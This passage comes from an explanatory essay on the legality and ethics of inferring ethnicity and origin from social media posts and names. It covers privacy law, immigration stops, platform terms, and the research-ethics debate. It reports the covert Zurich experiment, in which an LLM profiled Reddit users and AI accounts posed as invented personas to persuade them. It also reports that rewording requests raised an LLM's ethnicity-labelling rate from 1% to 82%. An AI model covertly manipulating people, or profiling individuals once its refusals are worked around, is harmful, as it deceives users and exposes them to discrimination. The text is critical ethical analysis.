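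The passage on immigration status in TikTok's privacy notice was about what people disclose in their own posts or in surveys, and the earlier notice had very similar wording. State laws require companies to list the sensitive data they handle, so TikTok has to list immigration status even if it only holds a video in which someone talks about their visa. The notice was therefore not evidence that TikTok infers anyone's status. Users still had some reason to worry, because a post about a visa is personal data that the government can demand from the company, whatever the company's reason for holding it.

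### Apparent ethnicity and immigration stops

*Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo* concerned immigration officers who guess people's ethnicity from how they look and speak. A federal judge in Los Angeles had barred officers from stopping people solely on the basis of four factors, alone or combined: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, being at a place such as a car wash, and type of work. On 8 September 2025, the Supreme Court suspended the judge's order while the case continued, without giving reasons. Three justices dissented.

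The only explanation came from Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote for himself. He said that apparent ethnicity can't justify a stop on its own but can be a "relevant factor" alongside others, a position the Court had taken in 1975. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the government could now seize anyone who looks Latino, speaks Spanish and appears to do low-wage work. In a different case that December, Kavanaugh wrote that officers must not make such stops based on race or ethnicity, which seems to allow less than many readers thought his first opinion did.

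Kavanaugh put the share of people in the Los Angeles region who are there unlawfully at about 10%. If half of the region's residents are Latino, and 80% of those without legal status are Latino, then 16% of Latino residents lack legal status. Under these assumptions, being Latino raises the probability that a resident lacks status from 10% to 16%, but an officer who assumed that a Latino resident lacked status would still be wrong 84% of the time.

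The order doesn't settle whether an agency may count a program's guess about ethnicity among the factors for a stop. It concerns the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures, so it governs the stop but barely addresses the database that may have led officers there.

### Platform terms

X's developer policy forbids inferring a user's racial or ethnic origin or storing such inferences. It permits aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, such as usernames or user IDs. A researcher could therefore publish the estimated share of Black users in a sample but could not keep a file of usernames labelled by race.

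The two rules are in tension because most group estimates need a label or a probability for each person, at least briefly. The exception makes sense only if the program discards these immediately, as LinkedIn's does. That protects users but prevents anyone from checking the labels later. Like Article 9, X's list doesn't mention nationality, so it wouldn't explicitly cover the method Kim and colleagues used to assign nationalities to Twitter users.

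Meta's terms prohibit developers from using its data to discriminate by ethnicity or national origin, or to decide who qualifies for housing, jobs, credit or immigration status. Platform terms like these are contracts, which limits their reach. In 2024 a US court found that Meta's terms did not prohibit the data company Bright Data from collecting public pages without logging in.

### A list of profiles for sale

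Suppose an American firm collects five million public profiles without logging in, uses an LLM to label each one with an ethnicity and a country of origin, and sells the list. The list includes Nadia in Detroit and her cousin Rami in Berlin.

The GDPR applies in Rami's case even if the firm has no office in Europe, provided that its profiling amounts to monitoring the behaviour of people there. The ethnicity column is special category data even if the label is wrong, so the firm needs an exception to process it. Rami never consented. The firm might cite the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", but Rami published a name and some photos, and the firm inferred the ethnicity label itself.

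The case is less clear when a user's profile reads "proud Arab", because the firm could say it only copied a public statement. However, the Court reads the exception for such statements narrowly. In *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta*, it held that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event did not allow Meta to use other data about it for adverts. Even if an exception applied, the firm would need an ordinary legal ground for holding the data, and would normally have to tell people that they are on the list.

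The firm would have a better argument if it deleted the ethnicity column and kept "country of origin: Lebanon", but the argument would still be weak if it had inferred the country from names and language. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but fines can be hard to collect. European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search tool from public photos, tens of millions of euros, and in 2023 France added €5.2 million because the company had not complied.

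Nadia has much less protection. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that collecting public profiles probably does not break the main US hacking law. Michigan had no general privacy law at the start of 2026, so nothing there stops the firm from labelling her. In Maryland, the firm would need to explain why the ban on selling sensitive data doesn't apply. It would probably argue that her profile is public, since state privacy laws exclude information that people have made public themselves.

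That reply shouldn't work, because Nadia published her name and her posts but not the word "Arab". California's attorney general took a similar view in a 2022 opinion on people's right to see the data that businesses hold about them. The opinion treats an inference as personal information even if the business drew it from public sources. A Californian could therefore ask to see the label and tell the firm to stop selling it.

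US federal law restricts lists of people's inferred ethnicity according to who buys them and for what use. A landlord who used such a list to screen out Arab tenants would break the Fair Housing Act. A firm that marketed the list for screening tenants or job applicants would also have to follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people the right to see and dispute their files. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle charges under that act. It had sold recruiters profiles compiled partly from social networks, and some of the profiles listed ethnicity. A 2024 law also bars brokers from selling data on Americans' ethnicity to buyers controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

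None of these federal laws stops the firm from selling the list to an American advertiser or to ICE. Nadia would probably never learn that she was on it. If a landlord bought the list and turned her down, she would have to find out about the list and show that it was the reason.

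## Whether and when such inference is justified

Laws and platform rules don't settle whether inferring someone's ethnicity is justified. An American firm can lawfully sell an advertiser a list that labels Nadia Khoury as Arab, though the sale may still be wrong, and a health researcher may break a platform's ban on inferring ethnicity without hurting anyone. Most of the ethical disagreement is about how people use the guess and what happens to it afterwards.

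### What nobody could learn without it

Suppose 40% of the Black users in a sample of posts describe trouble getting a doctor's appointment, compared with 20% of everyone else. If 5% of the sample is Black, the overall figure is 21%, which does not show the gap. Golder and colleagues argue that correcting health disparities requires evidence of what causes them, and that Twitter gives researchers access to people they may struggle to reach in other ways. *Leveraging Social Media to Promote Public Health Knowledge*, an early example of such research, studied cancer awareness using a classifier trained on users who had written sentences such as "I'm Asian".

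Inference can also show which groups are underrepresented in a sample. A health agency that reads posts to spot the side effects of a vaccine will learn little about groups that rarely post, and it can reweight its sample only if it can estimate each group's share. Migration researchers also have a reason to infer origin, because official figures lag behind events such as the departures from Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria.

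None of these researchers needs to know whether Nadia is Arab. If they don't count minorities, the harm falls largely on the people the objections are meant to protect. But this argument depends on the estimates being accurate. Wood-Doughty and colleagues, who defend this kind of inference, warn that an apparent difference between groups in a small sample may come from misclassification. The error rates described earlier are often highest for minorities.

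### Public posts and private expectations

Many researchers think a program does users no wrong by reading posts that anyone can read. *Birds of a feather?*, a study of false claims about bird flu on X, guessed users' ethnicity from their names and said that public data required neither consent nor approval from an ethics board. According to Wood-Doughty and colleagues, American ethics boards generally treat passive monitoring of social media as exempt because the data are public.

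The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that people share information in a setting with its own expectations, and that moving it to another setting can wrong them even if it was never secret. Casey Fiesler, who studies research ethics, makes a similar point in How We Get To Next's *Together in Public*. She says Twitter users know that the world can see their posts, but expect their readers to be mostly their followers, "not a room full of scientists". *Privacy in Public?* (2023) argues that researchers have come to trivialise consent because posts are public.

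*“Participant” Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (Fiesler and Proferes, 2018) found that few of the Twitter users surveyed knew that researchers could use their public tweets, and that most thought researchers should need consent. Their comfort with this use depended a great deal on what the tweets were about. More users may know about it now, since the survey predates the public debate about training LLMs on posts.

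Headwaters Economics' *Measuring Americans’ Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data* summarises a survey that asked people to rate hypothetical research scenarios. Respondents were most comfortable when researchers obtained consent beforehand, less comfortable when researchers told people afterwards, and least comfortable when nobody told them. They rated health science as the most appropriate field. They were also more concerned about research than about a platform using the same data to improve itself, although the platform holds far more of their data.

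These answers don't rule out all inference. People object to some uses and accept others, and they accept health research most readily. But people who accept that a researcher may read a post have not necessarily accepted that software may combine thousands of posts to infer a fact the writer never stated. Nadia chose to post about her sister's wedding, but she didn't choose to label herself "Arab", so the argument that she made the information public herself applies only to the wedding.

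### Consent, and other people's consent

Asking for consent would answer much of this objection, but it can defeat the purpose of the research. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 users in the health researcher's sample are Arab American. If only 30% of them agree to take part, perhaps because they worry about who will see the data, and 60% of the other users agree, 1,500 of the 28,500 participants will be Arab American. That is 5.3% instead of 10%, and the researcher can't tell from those figures that the true share is nearly twice as large.

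Participants' consent also doesn't cover their friends and relatives. If Nadia's cousins join a study and share their friend lists, a program can infer her ethnicity from their profiles alone, even though she never agreed to it. A researcher could avoid this by using only what each consenting person posted and labelling nobody else. This would lose some accuracy, since data about friends often helps a classifier.

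The best argument for inferring ethnicity or national origin without consent is that the results are reported only as totals and nobody contacts the users or treats them differently. That argument doesn't apply to an experiment at the University of Zurich. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, describes three versions of the replies. In the personalised version, an LLM first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

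*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) describes a study whose researchers did not tell Reddit users about the experiment. The accounts posting the AI-generated comments posed as, among others, a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The university formally warned the lead researcher but described the risks as minimal.

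Whether or not hiding the AI was justified, profiling the posters barely made the replies more persuasive. Personalised replies changed the poster's mind 18.0% of the time, compared with 16.8% for replies written without a profile. The study had 478 usable posts, so with three groups of similar size the gap is about two posts. The researchers could not have known this in advance, but the case for guessing strangers' ethnicity to persuade them is now weak.

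A moderator of the forum told Retraction Watch that the team happily gives data to researchers who ask. The objection was that this group had not asked and was "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data". This distinction is close to Nissenbaum's view and seems a better dividing line than whether the posts are public, since they were equally public in both cases. Observation can also cause harm, because someone may act on the results later.

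### Right labels and wrong labels

Lockhart and colleagues argue that software which assigns people an identity denies them a say in it, especially those who chose an ambiguous name to keep others from inferring their identity. They cite evidence that people find it more harmful to be misgendered by an algorithm than by a person, though this may not hold for ethnicity.

Even a correct label can harm a person by exposing them. Lockhart and colleagues note that some people depend on passing as members of another group to gain freedoms they would otherwise lack. Exposure can also be fatal, as it was in December 1975, early in Lebanon's civil war, when militiamen at Beirut checkpoints murdered people because of the religion shown on their identity cards.

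Better software reduces only the first of these harms. Suppose 500 of a platform's 10,000 users belong to a minority.

| | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Members correctly labelled | 300 | 475 |
| Members missed | 200 | 25 |
| Outsiders labelled as members | 475 | 95 |
| All wrong labels | 675 | 120 |

The stronger classifier is better for a health study. If a hostile government used it to arrest everyone on the resulting list, the government would arrest fewer people in total, 570 instead of 775, but more members of the minority, 475 instead of 300.

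One way to test any use is to ask whether it would become better or worse if the classifier never made a mistake. An audit of job adverts would become better, because it could detect every gap between groups. A landlord's screening out of Arab tenants would become worse, because it would miss none of them. The police in Maharashtra would gain nothing, because a person's dialect doesn't establish their citizenship. In the last two cases, promising to improve the software doesn't answer the objection.

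A landlord who uses inferred ethnicity to discriminate against tenants commits the same wrong as one who uses a form on which they stated it. But tenants can leave a form blank, and inference also puts at risk people who had kept their ethnicity to themselves. Someone who supplies the labels for this purpose therefore shares the blame.

The test covers the purpose of an inference but largely leaves out what happens to the stored data. An audit with a good purpose can still leave behind a list that someone later steals, buys or subpoenas. Errors give the people on that list some protection, because they can plausibly deny a label that is often wrong. In the example, a label from the weaker classifier is right 39% of the time, compared with 83% for the stronger one. As classifiers improve, the case for deleting individual labels gets stronger, even when the work that produced them was harmless.

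### Findings that hurt a group

Suppose a classifier recognises Arab Americans mainly by their posts in Arabic. Of 1,000 Arab American users, 200 post in Arabic, many of them recent immigrants, and 40% of these 200 doubt vaccines. Among the other 800, 15% do. The rate among all 1,000 is 20%, but the researcher will report about 40%. If Nadia's patients read that figure in a newspaper, it could affect how they see her, whether or not she was in the sample.

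Correct findings can also cause harm, as the Eritrean example in the discussion of the EU asylum agency showed. Lockhart and colleagues point out that research ethics focuses on harm to individual participants and does not cover these wider harms. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a case in which researchers had ethical approval for a study of public Reddit posts but retracted the paper after it distressed the community they had studied.

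One argument for publishing findings about ethnic groups is that silence also hurts them, because a minority that nobody counts has no figures with which to demand a clinic or show that employers turn its members away. This is a strong argument for publishing carefully, but it does not justify publishing every finding. Golder and colleagues complain that health researchers often treat race as a cause of poor health, when it is a proxy for how the health system and society treat people. They write that "health disparities are driven by racism, not race". A researcher who reports only that one group is less healthy invites readers to blame the group.

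Golder and colleagues recommend including members of the studied population as advisers, under the slogan "Nothing about us without us". In the vaccine example, an Arab American doctor reading a draft would probably ask why the sample contained so many people who post in Arabic. Getting that feedback takes only an email, and the researcher could not have got it from an accuracy score.

### Do categories harden when software uses them?

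Lockhart and colleagues object to the sorting itself. They argue that a name has no true race to discover, so name software measures a cultural consensus about which names go with which groups. They also see automated sorting as continuing colonial and eugenic projects that controlled populations by classifying them, and they note that other people's perceptions can influence how someone sees their own race.

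Defenders of inferring ethnicity answer that the categories already exist. Landlords and employers use them, and nobody can measure racial discrimination without recording race in some form. There is evidence that official categories also influence how people identify themselves. In interviews, Afro-Latino participants ticked fewer boxes when the question changed. But those participants saw the form. People never see a label that a researcher's computer deletes after a second, so it can't change how they think of themselves.

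The labels researchers choose can still influence which groups other people believe exist. If every study sorts Americans into White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, Arab Americans are counted as White, which hides any disadvantage they face. The categories depend heavily on who draws up the list. A British scheme that Golder and colleagues describe, for example, has separate categories for Jewish people and for Greek or Turkish people. Wood-Doughty and colleagues add that people may treat a descriptive model as a standard. If a classifier associates Black users with African American English, people could come to use it to judge who writes like a Black person, although many Black Americans don't write that way.

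Researchers could once say that their data allowed only four groups. With an LLM they can choose almost any list of groups, so they are now responsible for the choice. Dasanaike presents this freedom as an advantage in countries such as France, which bans the collection of ethnic data, and Turkey, which avoids it for political reasons, because the method "circumvents these barriers". But a ban may be a considered decision, and a foreign researcher with an LLM and a list of French names can override it for a whole population. French minorities might welcome the figures, since they have few others with which to prove discrimination, but the researcher should at least ask some of them first.

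### Should researchers release their tools?

Wood-Doughty and colleagues considered the risk that someone might use their classifier to track or harass minorities, but gave two arguments for releasing it. The first was that platform moderators could use the same open tools to fight automated harassment. The second was that harassment of minorities is already extremely widespread, so the tools would do more good than harm in the hands of researchers and moderators.

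The first argument holds only for abuse that moderators can see. If a harasser uses a classifier to pick targets and then insults them on the same platform, a moderator running the same classifier might notice that the victims all have the same label. But someone who uses it to compile a list of addresses leaves no evidence there. The second argument shows that harassers don't need the tool, but it could still help them find more victims with less effort.

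The researchers made their code public but restricted access to the trained models and the data. Applicants needed approval from an ethics board and had to sign an agreement that allowed only population-level analysis and banned targeting individuals by ethnicity.

General-purpose LLMs have made much of this debate outdated. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could instruct an LLM to infer a user's demographics from their public posts. Small private copies are also cheap and run on an ordinary computer. Dasanaike trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,200 Florida names that Gemini had labelled. On 300 other voters, it was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for BISG.

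An LLM's refusals are not a dependable substitute for an agreement. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested four versions of a request to classify 200 North Carolina voters. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled between 1% and 82% of them, depending on the wording. The versions that produced more labels also produced less accurate ones, and this loss of accuracy hinders careless users more than determined ones.

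The argument by Wood-Doughty and colleagues that one more classifier adds little danger is stronger now than when they made it. Releasing one is also less useful, since researchers who need labels can use an LLM instead. The conditions now do little to keep the capability from people who would misuse it.

Restrictions on sharing still make sense for the data. A file of 135,000 real accounts labeled by ethnicity is a list of people, and the availability of LLMs doesn't make it safe to share. Pipal and colleagues plan to publish their analysis code and remove direct identifiers from the voter records. They will share only totals for 300 political scientists whose perceived race an assistant had coded, so outsiders can't check those labels. The field already has too little checking, as only five of the 67 studies that Golder and colleagues reviewed linked to available code or data.

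### What each safeguard prevents

No single safeguard deals with all of these harms.

| Safeguard | Wrong labels | Exposure through right labels | Labelling without consent | Harmful findings about a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people | Prevents most | Depends on storage | Prevents | No effect |
| Linking survey answers to accounts, with consent | Prevents most | Depends on storage | Prevents, except for friends | No effect |
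| Publishing group estimates only | Hides them | Prevents, if the labels are deleted | No effect | No effect |
| Declining to label doubtful cases | Reduces | No effect on confident labels | No effect | Can make worse |
| Ethics review | Depends on the board | Depends on the board | Often exempts public data | Often outside its remit |
| Advisers from the group | Catches some | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces |

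Golder and colleagues' first recommendation is to ask people their ethnicity, and they consider self-description the only reliable measure of it. They add that contacting strangers through Twitter might count as spam under its terms. It is more practical to ask people who are already answering a survey for their usernames, as the British Social Attitudes survey did in 2015. This also lets researchers check a classifier, but a respondent's consent doesn't extend to the people they follow.

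**Group estimates** avoid publishing a list of individuals and can also be more accurate. Pipal and colleagues compared methods on about 20,000 North Carolina voters, where Black voters were 52.9 points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats. Every tool that gave each voter a single label understated this gap, by between 36% and 65%. BIRDiE, the statistical correction described earlier, used BISG probabilities to estimate the gap at 54.1 points without assigning anyone to a group. But BIRDiE did badly on neighbourhood income in Dasanaike's test, so researchers can't rely on it for every question. The platform's rules already point academics towards group estimates, though Golder and colleagues note that those rules may be aimed mainly at companies.

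**Declining to label doubtful cases** can be the worst option for statistics, even though it seems the most respectful because it leaves people with ambiguous names alone. Among the White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters in the same sample, Haiku labelled only 50.5%, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. But it left 75% of Black voters unlabelled, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters. Its labels implied that the full sample was 9.7% Black, when the actual figure was 25%.

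Within groups, the unlabelled voters also differed from the labelled ones. Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were younger on average than Black voters overall. The true age gap between White and Black voters was 4.3 years, but Haiku's labels gave a gap of 10.3 years. Using a second program's guesses for the unlabelled voters nearly removed the error in age but increased the error in party registration. A classifier that declines to label some people may protect some individuals but produce misleading statistics about their group.

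Haiku's refusals don't protect the voters it does label. When it called a voter Black, it was right 95.8% of the time, the highest figure of any tool in the study, so those labels would be the hardest to deny. One sign that refusals are related to privacy is that Haiku labelled 53.8% of voters from the full name alone, but only 31.1% when the request also gave the county. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the model refuses more when a request looks like a question about an identifiable person.

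How ethics review works depends on how a board understands its role. The Zurich experiment had approval, and the bird flu researchers didn't think they needed it. A 2021 study of research on Reddit, cited by Retraction Watch, found that only 13.9% of papers mentioned a term such as "institutional review board". After the Zurich case, the faculty's ethics committee said it would review more strictly and coordinate with online communities before such experiments, according to SWI swissinfo.ch. The outlet also reported that officials were concerned about possible breaches of data protection law, particularly the apparent profiling of some users. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that even Reddit learned of the experiment only afterwards, so requiring the community's agreement would have stopped it.

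### Lockhart's five principles

Lockhart and colleagues offer five rules for anyone who infers race or gender from names:

1. **Refuse when refusing is right.** Scholars seldom infer sexuality, disability or class from names, however useful that would be, and should ask why race is different.
2. **Match the method to the question.** A name shows how others may see a person, so it suits a study of whether journals reject papers by authors with East Asian names. It doesn't suit studies of self-identity or legal status.
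3. **Fit the model to the population.** In Indramayu, a regency in Indonesia, the choice between a Javanese, Indonesian or Arabic name is a strong sign of how religious a family is. A model built on that knowledge would fail elsewhere.
4. **Use only groups that the tool recognises well.** The study of journals compared East Asian names with British-origin ones and did not try to tell Black Americans from White Americans.
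5. **Publish only group estimates, and check them on the population in question**, for example by surveying part of it.

*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) calls some published positions on the ethics of name-based inference "insufficiently radical", and a critic who shares that view might want the first rule to cover nearly everything. The second rule already excludes a good deal, including guessing anyone's immigration status from a name, however accurate the software.

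The rules conflict in places. Read strictly, the second would stop the health researcher from estimating how many users would call themselves Arab American, while the fifth allows the estimate if a survey shows how wrong it is. The fifth seems the better guide here, because the survey measures self-identity directly and the names only extend that measurement to more people.

The fourth rule has a greater drawback. The groups that older tools recognised worst, including Black, Filipino and Middle Eastern people, are among those a study of disparities most needs to include. Lockhart and colleagues accept that some questions will go unstudied as a result. LLMs have reduced this problem for Black Americans, whom the best models recognise far more often than surname tables do, but improvement for one group is not evidence of improvement for others.

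A health researcher would have to test an LLM on Arab Americans before trusting its count of them. A random survey of 500 Americans would include only about five to eight Arab Americans, so the researcher would probably have to recruit through Arab American organisations. People who join such organisations may well post about being Arab more often than others do, in which case the test would overstate the LLM's accuracy.
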